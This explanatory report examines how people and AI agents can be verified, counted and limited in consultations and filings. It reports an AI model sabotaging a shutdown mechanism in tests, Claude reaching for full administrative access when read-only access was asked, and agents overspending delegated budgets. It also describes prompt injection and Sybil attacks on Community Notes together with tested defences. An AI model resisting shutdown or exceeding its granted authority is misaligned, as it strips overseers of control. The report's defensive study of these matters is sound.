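| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |

When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. If buyers have to pay for failures too, the price of each successful American verification rises to about 29 cents with the better vendor and $1.24 with the worse one.

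The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. So a stricter authority can make evasion much more expensive, but only for services that require a domestic number. On Facebook, most users wouldn't notice that a fake account posting about American elections was registered in Russia.

Whether these costs deter anyone depends on what the submissions are worth. A company with millions at stake in a new regulation would hardly notice $3,000, or even $49,300, but a lone enthusiast probably would. Where each false identity could collect 60 euros, none of the prices in the table is high enough.

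### Credentials that prove someone is a person

Governments can issue identities that are much harder to fake than a phone number, and the tax office may need the homeowner's legal identity anyway. But a consultation or discussion forum may want to let people take part anonymously. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to enforce quotas without learning anyone's name. It builds on research into anonymous credentials that began in the 1980s.

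A personhood credential works roughly as follows. Someone shows an issuer a passport or other evidence of being a real person. The issuer puts a credential on her phone and refuses to give her a second one. Her phone gives each website she visits a different pseudonym, along with a *zero-knowledge proof* that the pseudonym belongs to the holder of a valid credential. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If she returns to a site, it can recognise her pseudonym and apply its quota. Nobody can link her pseudonyms on different sites through the credential, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

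Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that no single organisation can decide who counts as a person. This weakens the quota somewhat. If a consultation accepts five issuers and allows one submission per credential, a person can submit five times, and a campaign of 10,000 submissions needs at least 2,000 people. This is still a much tighter limit than phone numbers provide.

The largest such project is World, co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It scans people's irises and has offered them cryptocurrency for taking part. World reported 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, and The Daily Perspective's *World ID's Agent Kit offers proof of human backing for AI bots* (2026) puts the number of verified people at nearly 18 million by March 2026. That is about 0.2% of the world's population, so any service that required World's credential would exclude almost everyone. Government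 documents reach far more people, but Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official ID and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for use online.

World has since extended its system to agents. A toolkit called AgentKit lets verified people delegate their proof of personhood to an agent (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). If someone runs fifty agents, a ticket seller can count all of them against that person's limit. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, the toolkit works with x402, a payment protocol for agents, so a website could set both a price and a quota. People can now also link coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex to their World ID (Unchained, *World expands AgentKit*).

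### Whether the person acted

A personhood credential shows that a real person enrolled and that someone now controls the credential, but not that this person wrote a submission, read it or knew about it. Adler and colleagues expect that if services set no limits, people in "authentication farms" will verify accounts and hand them over to AI. In a similar trade, people already solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, for a fraction of a cent each.

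A quota limits each credential to a few submissions, so a dishonest campaign has to recruit many people. If each person charged $5, 10,000 credentials would cost $50,000, and any of the sellers might reveal the scheme. Personhood credentials therefore make mass false submissions more expensive and riskier, even though they don't show whether a participant was willing or paid.

When people delegate to agents, they are less directly involved in each act. An agent with a delegated proof is meant to work while its principal does something else, and an attacker who hijacks the agent could misuse the proof until someone revokes it. According to a draft hosted by the IETF (2026), an internet standards body, no standard element yet establishes that a verified live person is behind an agent's recorded action. The draft proposes a biometric check to establish this. Such a check could show that the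 homeowner was present when she authorised the agent, but not that she read what it later filed.

Whether a person types a request or delegates it may not matter for a quota, since an office that wants at most one request per person gets that either way. It matters more when officials treat the number of messages as a measure of public feeling. If the Southern California air-quality board had required personhood credentials, it would have been much harder to send emails in residents' names without their knowledge, but 20,000 valid credentials would not have shown that 20,000 people cared about gas appliances.

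### Adding capacity instead

RadicalxChange, a group that promotes new democratic methods, opposes friction on the grounds that friction can't distinguish a coordinated bot campaign from "a constituent who finally found the words". It wants governments to become able to listen to more people. It has asked the US House of Representatives to try this in five to ten members' offices, using software that groups similar letters and looks for positions that appeal to people who usually disagree. Ten thousand letters making the same point would count as one view, so senders would gain nothing from volume.

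This suits consultations, where officials want to know which arguments and concerns exist. It is less useful for appeals, because each homeowner is owed a decision about her own house. But if forty appeals reveal the same error in one street's valuations, the tax office could correct them all without waiting for the other residents to appeal.

Looking for agreement across groups is known as *bridging*, and its best-studied use is Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers write and rate notes that correct misleading posts. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe its core, which fits a simple formula to all past ratings:

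predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers that the system infers from people's ratings. When a note appeals only to raters on one side, the last term accounts for their support and the note's quality score stays low. When raters with opposing viewpoints all like it, the last term can't account for their support, so the quality score rises. X publishes a note if the score exceeds a threshold, typically 0.40.

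RadicalxChange acknowledges that someone could game such a system by inventing constituents who disagree about everything except one point. Selvam and colleagues simulated this attack using Community Notes data. False accounts first built up rating histories that made them look politically diverse, then all supported the same note. Up to 10.7% of notes with below-median quality scores needed fewer than ten extra ratings to cross the threshold. The simulation covered only the core formula, without X's other defences, and the team, which includes X employees, has since added protections against the attack.

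Fake groups can also suppress views. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in simulations that coordinated raters could block every helpful note of a chosen kind, without affecting other notes, once they made up about 20% of all raters. Reaching that share in a consultation with 1,000 genuine participants would take 250 fake ones, whose American phone verifications would cost $65 in total. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) points out that nobody has formally characterised the guarantees bridging provides, so its weaknesses have to be found by experiment.

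A quota can't stop one participant from manipulating software that summarises opinions, because a single comment may be enough. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) finds that prompt injection can amplify some opinions or erase others when language models draft consensus statements from people's comments. A combination of defences, including a filter for suspicious comments, substantially reduced the problem.

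Bridging defeats floods of identical letters, but an attacker may need only a handful of convincing false participants instead of the thousands a simple count would require. RadicalxChange relies on checking where submissions come from to catch these false participants. Those checks have to establish whether ten accounts belong to ten people, which is also a problem for quotas.

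## Agent identity and the problem of counting agents

A quota per person requires a way to tell people apart, and the second premise of the case requires the same for agents. People are easy to count because each has one body, but agents have no bodies, and software can copy, split or merge them instantly. Anyone who issues agent identifiers therefore first has to decide what an identifier refers to.

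### Six things an identifier could refer to

Suppose the homeowner's agent starts work on her appeal on Monday. It makes twenty copies of itself to look up house prices on twenty streets. On Tuesday the operator replaces the underlying model with a newer one. An identifier on the finished appeal could refer to any of the following:

- the *model weights*, the numbers that training produced and that every copy of the model shares
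- the *configured product*, meaning the model with the instructions and tools that the operator sells it with
- a *running process*, one copy of the software at work on a computer
- a *session*, one continuous history of instructions, actions and results
- the homeowner's *account* with the operator
- the homeowner herself, as principal

The weights are a poor way to tell agents apart, because the homeowner and a fraudster may use the same model. The same weights can also behave like different agents. *different senses in which two ais can be the same*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model trained one way to write code and another way to critique it, and suggests that it could be useful to think of the two as separate agents. An identifier for the weights is still useful for a recall. If researchers discover that a model leaks bank details, every office that deals with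 agents will want to know which agents run on it.

When the agent splits into twenty processes and each has its own identifier, the tax office counts twenty agents where the homeowner thinks she has one. A limit of one request per identifier would allow her twenty requests, and blocking one process would leave nineteen running. Limits and blocks work better on accounts, or on principals if people can open several accounts. But if one copy attaches the wrong file to the appeal, an investigator needs to know which copy it was and what it had read beforehand, and the session is the right unit for that.

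The model swap on Tuesday changes the weights in the middle of the task, while the homeowner's instructions, her account identifier and the office's case number stay the same. The unchanged identifier helps the office keep track of the case, but a year of careful filings from that account is weak evidence about a model the operator installed yesterday. A reputation is more informative if it is recorded for a specific combination of account and product version.

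Some copies of an agent exist only briefly. One that fetches a single price might last 20 milliseconds. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a national registry for companies run by AI, and expect each check against it to take 100 to 300 milliseconds, which is five to fifteen times the copy's lifetime. The copy would have to carry a credential that its parent had signed in advance and that the recipient could check without contacting anyone. Nobody could revoke this credential in time, but it could expire after a second. The record of what the copy did has to last much longer, since a complaint may arrive months later.

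Shared memory creates a different problem. If two of the homeowner's sessions read and write the same notes, an attacker who plants an instruction through one session may also gain control of the other. Blocking only the first session would not be enough, so the operator has to treat everything that reads from that memory as one unit, which might be an account or, in a large company, a whole department.

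Different purposes therefore call for different identifiers:

| Purpose | Most useful identifier |
|---|---|
| Recalling a faulty model | Model weights or product version |
| Stopping an agent that has run out of control | Running process, with links to its copies |
| Blocking or slowing down a troublesome user | Account |
| Enforcing a quota per person | Principal |
| Reconstructing an incident | Session |
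| Assigning blame | Principal, operator or developer |
| Building a reputation | Account and product version |

### The 2024 proposal

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made the first detailed proposal for agent identifiers in *IDs for AI Systems*, building on briefer suggestions in earlier work. Their ID consists of an identifier and information attached to it. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular plane and can be used to find its maintenance history.

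Chan and colleagues assign an ID to each instance, which in their paper is roughly a session. Two sessions with the same system can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has interfered with one of them. The ID has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. The tax office could use the first to look up the model's documentation and the second to find any incidents involving this particular session.

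The ID also contains links to the instance's ancestors and descendants. If a session splits, each branch gets a new ID with a link to the original. If two sessions merge, the result gets a new ID with links to both. These links are important because copies inherit the original's history, so if someone had slipped malicious instructions into the homeowner's session before it split, all twenty copies might follow them.

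In one of the paper's examples, a user's agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps through different companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone service records each sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police could probably trace the calls through internet addresses instead, so IDs might only save time in this case.

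A recipient can rely on an ID only if nobody has altered it in transit, its stated author issued it, it belongs to the instance presenting it, and the recipient trusts the author. Encryption, digital signatures and methods for binding an ID to an agent's output can address the first three conditions. Chan and colleagues leave aside the fourth and whether the attached information is accurate, though they note that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it.

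It is less obvious why a user would want a traceable agent. Chan and colleagues expect the pressure to come from websites and governments. Websites could slow down agents that have no ID, or let agents that have one skip CAPTCHAs. Governments could require IDs for large financial transactions. They cite HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol, as a precedent. It became the norm without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a shop that adopts HTTPS gains its customers' trust and gives up little, whereas a user with a traceable agent becomes easier to sue. Arbel and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, users will prefer their agents to be hard to trace.

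Users could also get around the system by pasting the history of one session into a new one, which breaks the link between the two sessions. People who run agents on their own computers have no company to issue IDs, so they could be locked out of services or forced to use a company's agent. An attacker who uses another person's ID could get an innocent user accused, so Chan and colleagues advise against treating IDs as conclusive evidence. They recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and want services to keep admitting agents without IDs.

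### A pseudonymous identifier for the tax appeal

In August 2026, 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies met to discuss infrastructure for agents. The scheme they designed, which Hadfield and colleagues describe, puts more weight on the person behind the agent than on the session. It would handle the homeowner's appeal roughly as follows:

1. **Registration.** Her agent registers with a third-party registry, which records that she is its principal.
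2. **Identifier.** The registry issues a *pairwise pseudonymous identifier*. The identifier means little by itself, but the registry can trace it to her.
3. **Profile.** The registry also holds an agent profile. This covers the agent's components, such as its model and the evaluations that the model has gone through, and it names the agent's provider and principal. It also sets out what the agent may do, here to file one appeal and pay a fee of up to 50 euros.
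4. **Checks.** The tax office decides how much it needs to know. If the agent only asks about the filing deadline, the office can ignore its identity. When the appeal arrives, the office can confirm that the identifier exists, or query particular parts of the profile. It needs the homeowner's name if only owners may appeal, whereas the payment company may need only the spending limit.
5. **Escrow.** A neutral third party can store the sensitive data, including the link between the identifier and the homeowner.
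6. **Disclosure.** If the agent publishes a tenant's bank details, the tenant can go to court, and the court can order the third party to reveal who was behind it.

Every step after the first depends on how carefully the registry checks who is registering. If a fraudster registers with forged papers, the court will obtain a false name. The agent also has to prove that the identifier is its own, for example by signing with a matching key.

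The word "pairwise" comes from login standards, where each website receives a different identifier for the same user, as with a personhood credential. If agent identifiers work the same way, a shop that banned a dishonest agent could not warn other shops by passing on its identifier. Only the registry could connect the agent's identifiers, so it would have to decide when to disclose an agent's bad reputation.

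Quotas raise a similar issue. Each agent registers separately, so someone with fifty agents might have fifty identifiers. An office could enforce a limit per person only if the registry revealed which identifiers share a principal, which it could do without naming the principal.

Hadfield and colleagues want any ID system to keep track of agents that fork, clone or merge, and to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They don't explain who would record each new copy. If the homeowner's twenty copies all shared one identifier, the tenant could still find out who sent them, which is probably enough to hold a person responsible. The tenant would need the operator's logs only to learn which copy made the mistake.

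They also think the scheme could start with voluntary adoption by industry, without new laws or a new public body. Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary adoption can go far enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to ask for its credentials, and a money launderer would prefer not to ask. A voluntary scheme would mostly help honest parties trust one another, and would do less to trace the agents that people most want to trace.

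### Who issues, revokes and sees

A central registry is one way to run such a system. Operators could instead sign certificates for their own agents, as Meta has begun to do for some of Muse's requests. Another option is the *decentralised identifier*, a format standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The owner creates the identifier and controls its keys without needing a registry's permission.

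| | Central registry | Operator's certificate | Decentralised identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | A public body or approved company | The company running the agent | The owner |
| Who can revoke it | The registry | The operator | The owner, though others can withdraw credentials attached to it |
| Who knows the principal | The registry or an escrow holder | The operator | Possibly nobody, unless a credential reveals it |
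| Who can see where the agent goes | The registry, if counterparties check with it each time | The operator | Often no single party |

Operators can act fastest. They already know their customers, and they can stop an agent as well as revoke its certificate. But they earn money from the customers they would have to expose, and the tax office would have to decide which of many operators to trust. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft specification, describes this problem more generally. An organisation that receives a request from another organisation's agent has to judge authority it did not issue, usually without a prior agreement between them.

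Decentralised identifiers give owners the most control, but they do nothing to stop a Sybil attack. The identifier would be useful to the tax office only with a credential from someone the office trusts, such as a statement from the land registry that its holder owns the house. The office would then depend on the credential's issuer.

Several groups are working on this approach. The Decentralized Identity Foundation has a working group on trusted AI agents (Caballero, *Reflections on AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe 2026*, 2026). In April, the identity company Vouched showed a W3C community group a framework called MCPI, which gives agents an identity, credentials for delegated tasks and an audit trail. The W3C group had begun enforcing a ban on agents on its mailing list so that every message could be attributed to an individual, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026).

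With a central registry, counterparties need to trust only one organisation, but a breach could expose everyone in it. As a middle course, Arbel and colleagues point to the system behind HTTPS, in which browsers accept certificates that lead back to any of several trusted authorities. Several approved registries could serve agents in the same way, though each would have to meet a common standard, because fraudsters would look for the most careless one.

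The tax office may not need any of these. If the homeowner already has a login for her taxes, she can use it to connect her agent, and the office will know whom the agent represents. Agent registries would be more useful to counterparties that have never dealt with the principal, such as a small shop or the tenant.

### Internet standards after November 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) held its 127th meeting in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026. Identifying agents was a recurring theme, but the main proposals are still drafts. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), by the digital-identity consultant Heather Flanagan, reports on a joint session of the OAuth working group and the WIMSE working group, which is responsible for how pieces of software identify themselves to each other. Participants discussed how OAuth's identifiers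 for software have not always distinguished between a program and a particular instance of it. This mattered less when a program did much the same thing for everyone who used it. With agents, the distinction determines whether an identifier refers to the product or to a particular session.

There are several competing drafts. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, compares three of them:

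- AIMS, short for AI Identity Management System, is a draft within the WIMSE group.
- AAuth, by Dick Hardt, is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards body.
- A different proposal, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. It is also called AAuth, although the two teams worked independently.

Work on tracing agents' actions is at an earlier stage. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked for an exploratory session on how to audit agents that act for users across many services. The IETF declined that request in July, but an AUDIT session took place in November. The accompanying draft, IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), sets out records that would let an investigator reconstruct the whole chain from the user's intent to the agents' actions, including each handover between agents. Replying to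 the proposers, the engineer Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on chains where some steps use cookies or older kinds of key instead of OAuth. Such steps could be common, because an agent that uses a website through an ordinary browser often logs in with a cookie.

Many other organisations are also active, including the International Organization for Standardization and the Linux Foundation. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) looked at the W3C and the IETF in October and found less direct duplication than one might expect. Even so, a tax office wanting to adopt a standard for agent identity today would have to take a risk on a draft.

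### Whether the law needs to count agents

These schemes all aim to lead from an agent to a person or company. Arbel and colleagues call this *thin* identity and argue that it will not be enough. In their view, the law will also need *thick* identity, which divides AI systems into lasting units that each have coherent goals. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do, so making people liable will prevent only some of the harm.
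2. Agents pursue goals and adjust to obstacles and costs, so a penalty that sets back an agent's goals can change what it does.
3. A penalty works only if it falls on the unit that has those goals.
4. The law therefore has to draw the boundaries between agents where the boundaries between their goals lie.

They illustrate the third step with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame for whatever Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If instead both are content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes while Betty carries on, so the law has to punish both. The right number of agents is two in the first case and one in the second, although both cases involve two bodies.

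Nobody can yet read an AI system's goals from its weights, and behaviour is an unreliable guide to them. Some evidence suggests that models distinguish between themselves and their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt warned that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models' goals extend to their copies, but the models may have been reacting to a more dramatic prompt.

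Their solution is to have AI systems act through an *A-corp*, a company that AI systems run and publicly identified people own, so that no one has to find the boundaries directly. The A-corp would hold the money and computing power its agents need. Whichever AI system controls the company's main key has a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals, because others might spend the money on something else. Companies that share control carelessly would go broke. Over time, the surviving companies would each behave like a single agent with coherent goals, and outsiders would not need to count the systems inside.

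A registry of owners and keys could plausibly provide the thin identity. The case for the thick identity relies on a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet, and it needs agents that care about the company's future. An agent whose only goal is to finish a task by tonight loses nothing if a court empties the company's account next year. Market selection would eventually remove companies run by such agents, but only after they had done damage. People could also set up a new company for each risky venture. Arbel and colleagues reply that registering and funding each one would cost money, so the defence again depends on how much an identity costs.

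The tax office has little need for thick identity, because the homeowner gave the instructions and can correct a bad appeal. The argument for thick identity is stronger for agents that run for months with little supervision, where the person behind them may have had no realistic way to prevent the harm.

### A known agent with no right to act

Suppose the homeowner sells her house on Wednesday and forgets about the agent, which files the appeal on Thursday. The agent's identifier is genuine and the registry correctly names her as its principal, but she no longer has any right to appeal. The Trust Graph's *The Authority Gap* presents this kind of case as the main weakness of schemes built around identity. Its example is a purchasing agent with a three-month-old credential. The credential's signature still passes every check, although the official who approved it has since left, the purchasing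 policy has changed and one type of supplier has become off limits.

The essay separates the software that acts, the person or organisation that answers for it, and the authority that connects the two. Identifiers can establish the first two. Authority is harder to record because it depends on the purpose and can lapse at any time, so someone has to check it when the software acts. The Trust Graph also warns that naming agents may tempt organisations to blame the agent, although the injured party needs a person or company to pursue.

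Authority can also exist without identity. As Flanagan points out, a service can check that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave that permission. A parcel depot, for example, could release a package to any agent with the right collection code.

Checking authority can make counting agents unnecessary. In the scheme of Arbel and colleagues, a bank checks only whether an agent's credential covers the payment, and doesn't need to know whether two requests came from the same agent. But a spending limit has to apply to all the copies of an agent jointly. If each of the twenty copies of the homeowner's agent could spend 50 euros, together they could spend 1,000.

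## Bounded permissions

The third premise of the case is that principals can limit an agent's authority and that the limits hold. Even if the tax office knows which agent filed an appeal and for whom, it still needs to know what the homeowner allowed the agent to do. A *bounded permission* is authority that she delegates within limits and can take back. A complete one has six parts:

| Part | The homeowner's permission | Who can check it |
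|---|---|---|
| Action | File an appeal | The tax office |
| Object | This year's valuation of her house | The tax office |
| Amount | One appeal, and a fee of up to 50 euros | The tax office and the payment company |
| Duration | Until the end of the month | Anyone who receives the permission |
| Purpose | To correct a valuation that is too high | Mostly nobody |
| Revocability | She can cancel it at any time | Anyone who asks whether it is still valid |

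Software can enforce the first four parts by comparing a request with a list, a number or a date. The homeowner can also write down a purpose, but software can only estimate whether a request serves it. Many of the hardest cases are acts that stay within the first four limits but defeat the purpose.

### Borrowed logins and delegated authority

The easiest way to let an agent act is to give it the homeowner's password. The agent can then do anything she can do on the tax office's website, including changing the bank account that receives her refunds, and she can stop it only by changing the password. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) points out that every later log also shows the agent's actions as hers.

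An agent with its own delegated authority can leave a more useful record. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, includes a sample token for an email assistant. The token identifies the agent instance and the user who delegated to it, gives the purpose, lists abilities such as reading and drafting email, and expires after 24 hours. If the tax office logged similar details, its entries for the appeal would compare as follows:

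| Log field | Agent using her password | Agent with delegated authority |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The homeowner | Agent instance 789 |
| On whose behalf | Blank | The homeowner |
| Under what permission | Her full account access | One appeal for this house, until the end of the month |
| What happened | Appeal filed | Appeal filed |

If the homeowner later denies filing the appeal, the first log is evidence against her and identifies no one else. An investigator can use the second log to work out whether the agent exceeded its permission or she granted more than she meant to.

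Developers often give agents borrowed credentials because OAuth, the usual standard for access tokens, fits agents badly. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes that a person consents at the time of the action and that authority passes only once, from one application to one service. Agents may act long after anyone consented, and they call several services in a single task. A developer who uses OAuth unchanged either lets the agent reuse its user's token or gives it a broad, long-lasting key.

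### Authenticated delegation, step by step

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues propose extending OAuth and its companion login standard, OpenID Connect, so that a service can verify three things: that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person allowed. The homeowner's appeal would work like this:

1. **Login.** She logs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms people's identities to other websites. It issues an ID token with information about her.
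2. **Registration.** She registers her agent with the same provider, or the agent's vendor does this in the background. The agent receives an agent-ID token, which carries its identifier and can also describe its abilities and limitations.
3. **Grant.** She signs a *delegation token*. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their digital fingerprints, and sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check for revocation.
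4. **Request.** The agent presents the tokens to the tax office along with the appeal.
5. **Check.** The office verifies her signature, confirms with the provider that the other two tokens are genuine, checks that the permission is still valid, and compares the appeal with its limits. If everything matches, the office accepts the appeal.

The references in the third step tie the grant to one person and one agent, so another agent can't combine the homeowner's delegation token with its own agent-ID token. The office needs to trust the identity provider, but it doesn't need to have dealt with the agent before.

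South and colleagues distinguish *resource scoping*, which lists the files, accounts or tools an agent may use, from *task scoping*, which describes the work it may do. Ordinary software can reliably enforce resource scoping because it either grants access to a folder or doesn't. Tasks are easier to describe in plain language, but a phrase like "sensitive data" means different things to different readers. South and colleagues therefore suggest that a language model translate the user's instructions into precise rules about resources for the user to review. In their example, a user allows the agent to access a project's directories but not its financial folders, and the model turns this into a rule that blocks a folder named "financials2023".

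The translation could easily miss a financial folder with a less obvious name, and the user might not notice. Models also sometimes try to use more authority than a task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal incident in which a person asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked the attempt.

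*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents a working protocol for agent delegation that verifies a simple token in under a fifth of a millisecond. Adoption is a bigger obstacle than speed. Prakash cites a 2025 scan that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 servers offering tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard. The standard has since added OAuth, but only as an option.

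### Authority that can only shrink

An agent may pass part of its work to other agents, which may do the same. The basic rule for such a chain is

delegate's authority ⊆ delegator's authority,

meaning that nobody can pass on authority they don't have. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, calculates each delegate's authority as the overlap between what the delegator holds and what the delegate's role requires. If the homeowner's agent may read house prices, file an appeal and pay a fee, and a research agent's role covers reading prices and news, the research agent may only read prices. Prohibitions work the other way and accumulate, so if the homeowner forbids contact with her neighbours, no agent further down the chain can lift the ban.

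In Prakash's protocol, the homeowner signs the first block of a token, and each agent that delegates adds a signed block with narrower limits. The tax office can check the whole chain at once. The check fails if any block grants more authority than the block before it.

Forbidding all delegation can make a system less safe. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* warns that agents then end up sharing credentials, because they have no way to pass on only part of their authority.

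### Twenty sub-agents and one budget

Suppose a firm lets its purchasing agent spend 500 euros, and the agent creates twenty sub-agents to buy different supplies. If each sub-agent inherits the 500-euro cap, the chain obeys the subset rule, but the sub-agents can together spend 20 × 500 = 10,000 euros. Copies of a single agent could overspend in the same way if each used the full limit.

The subset rule works for permission to read a file because reading a file doesn't use it up. But money that one agent spends is no longer available to the others, so somebody has to keep track of spending. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, note that Prakash's protocol limits the budget on each token but leaves the total to the software running the agents. They also cite earlier research that documented 63 cases of agents exceeding their budgets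 in real deployments.

One solution is to divide the money in advance. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires that, for every agent,

its own spending + the budgets of its sub-agents ≤ its own budget.

If every agent obeys this rule, together they can't exceed the original budget, however many levels of delegation there are. With 500 euros and twenty sub-agents, each could get 25 euros. They wouldn't need to communicate, but a sub-agent that needed a 40-euro printer cartridge couldn't buy it, even if the other nineteen had spent nothing.

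The alternative is a shared ledger from which every agent deducts money before spending it. This uses the budget more flexibly, but an agent that loses contact with the ledger has to stop. Zhu and Wang show that no design can avoid this choice, because if two disconnected agents can both spend the same remaining euro, they may both do so.

Agents can exceed a payment limit when a message gets lost, even if the payments are counted carefully. In Zhu and Wang's example, a firm authorises two payments, and a coordinator allots one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the confirmation never arrives, so the coordinator assumes that A has failed and makes its allotment available again. B uses it to make a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through. The agents have made three payments with authority for two, although each step looked reasonable. Zhu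 and Wang propose keeping the money reserved until the payment company confirms what happened. This preserves the limit but can lock up money for a long time.

A shared ledger also covers only the agents that draw on it. *FactGate* (2026) uses one to set a cumulative limit on the data that all the agents in one task may see. A second task for the same principal gets a separate ledger, so splitting a job into two tasks resets the limit.

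### Confused deputies and prompt injection

In 1988, the computer scientist Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to update the billing records of the company that ran it. Users could choose a file for some of its output, and one user chose the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records. Hardy called this the *confused deputy* problem, in which somebody misleads a program into using its authority for a purpose its owner never intended.

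An agent that drains its user's bank account because of a prompt injection is a confused deputy too. Such attacks can work because a language model receives its principal's instructions and the material it reads as one body of text, and can't reliably tell which parts to obey. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) observes that agents by default can call any of their tools at any time, even just after reading text from an attacker. This default increases the risk.

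Developers can train models to resist such instructions, which has helped a lot. Muruaga cites a competition in which some attacks succeeded against each of 13 leading models, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Anthropic later commissioned an evaluation of 720 attacks on three Claude models. None succeeded against any of the models when an automated check was applied to their actions, and an average of only 0.09% succeeded without the check. But the attackers had prepared those attacks against an older model, and new attacks may succeed more often.

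Muruaga argues that prompt injection is largely an authorisation problem. An agent with no way to send messages can't leak documents, whatever it reads. This is a good reason to withhold unnecessary tools, but it doesn't help an assistant that needs both the documents and the email account.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Researchers often test permission systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with simulated email, banking, travel and chat tools while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. In one of the simplest defences, a model chooses the tools a task needs before the agent starts. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), this defence reduced the success rate of attacks to 6.5%. The agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks, about the same as the 67.1% without any defence.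 A detector for injected instructions stopped nearly as many attacks but cut completed tasks to 42.1%. The agent used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the comparison between defences is more informative than the absolute rates.

More detailed rules can greatly reduce how much useful work an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which also used GPT-4o, reports that an agent with only the tool filter completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. It completed 62.5% under a policy that accounts for where the data in each action came from, and 33.2% under a policy that controls how information flows between tools.

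Muruaga ran a harsher test, which assumes that the attacker already controls the model. After the agent's first legitimate action, the test inserts the attacker's action directly. Six checks outside the model then decide whether to allow it. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, the success rates were:

| Type of attack | Without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money to an attacker | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
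| Deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Altering records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Twelve of the 18 attacks that still succeeded added events to a calendar. The user's task also involved writing something, and the checks couldn't distinguish that from the attack. On another benchmark, 60.4% of single-step harmful acts got through because they were within the agent's permissions. For example, an agent allowed to make payments might make one it wasn't meant to make.

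The checks also blocked legitimate work. Task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved such actions. The smaller loss depends on having someone who reviews requests properly.

### Approving without reading

There is now good evidence that people often miss dangerous permission requests. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. To test how well people catch dangerous requests, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands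 early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline usually called *approval fatigue*.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers may also have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own code. But these problems don't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%, and the finding fits what practitioners say about their own habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. Only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default.

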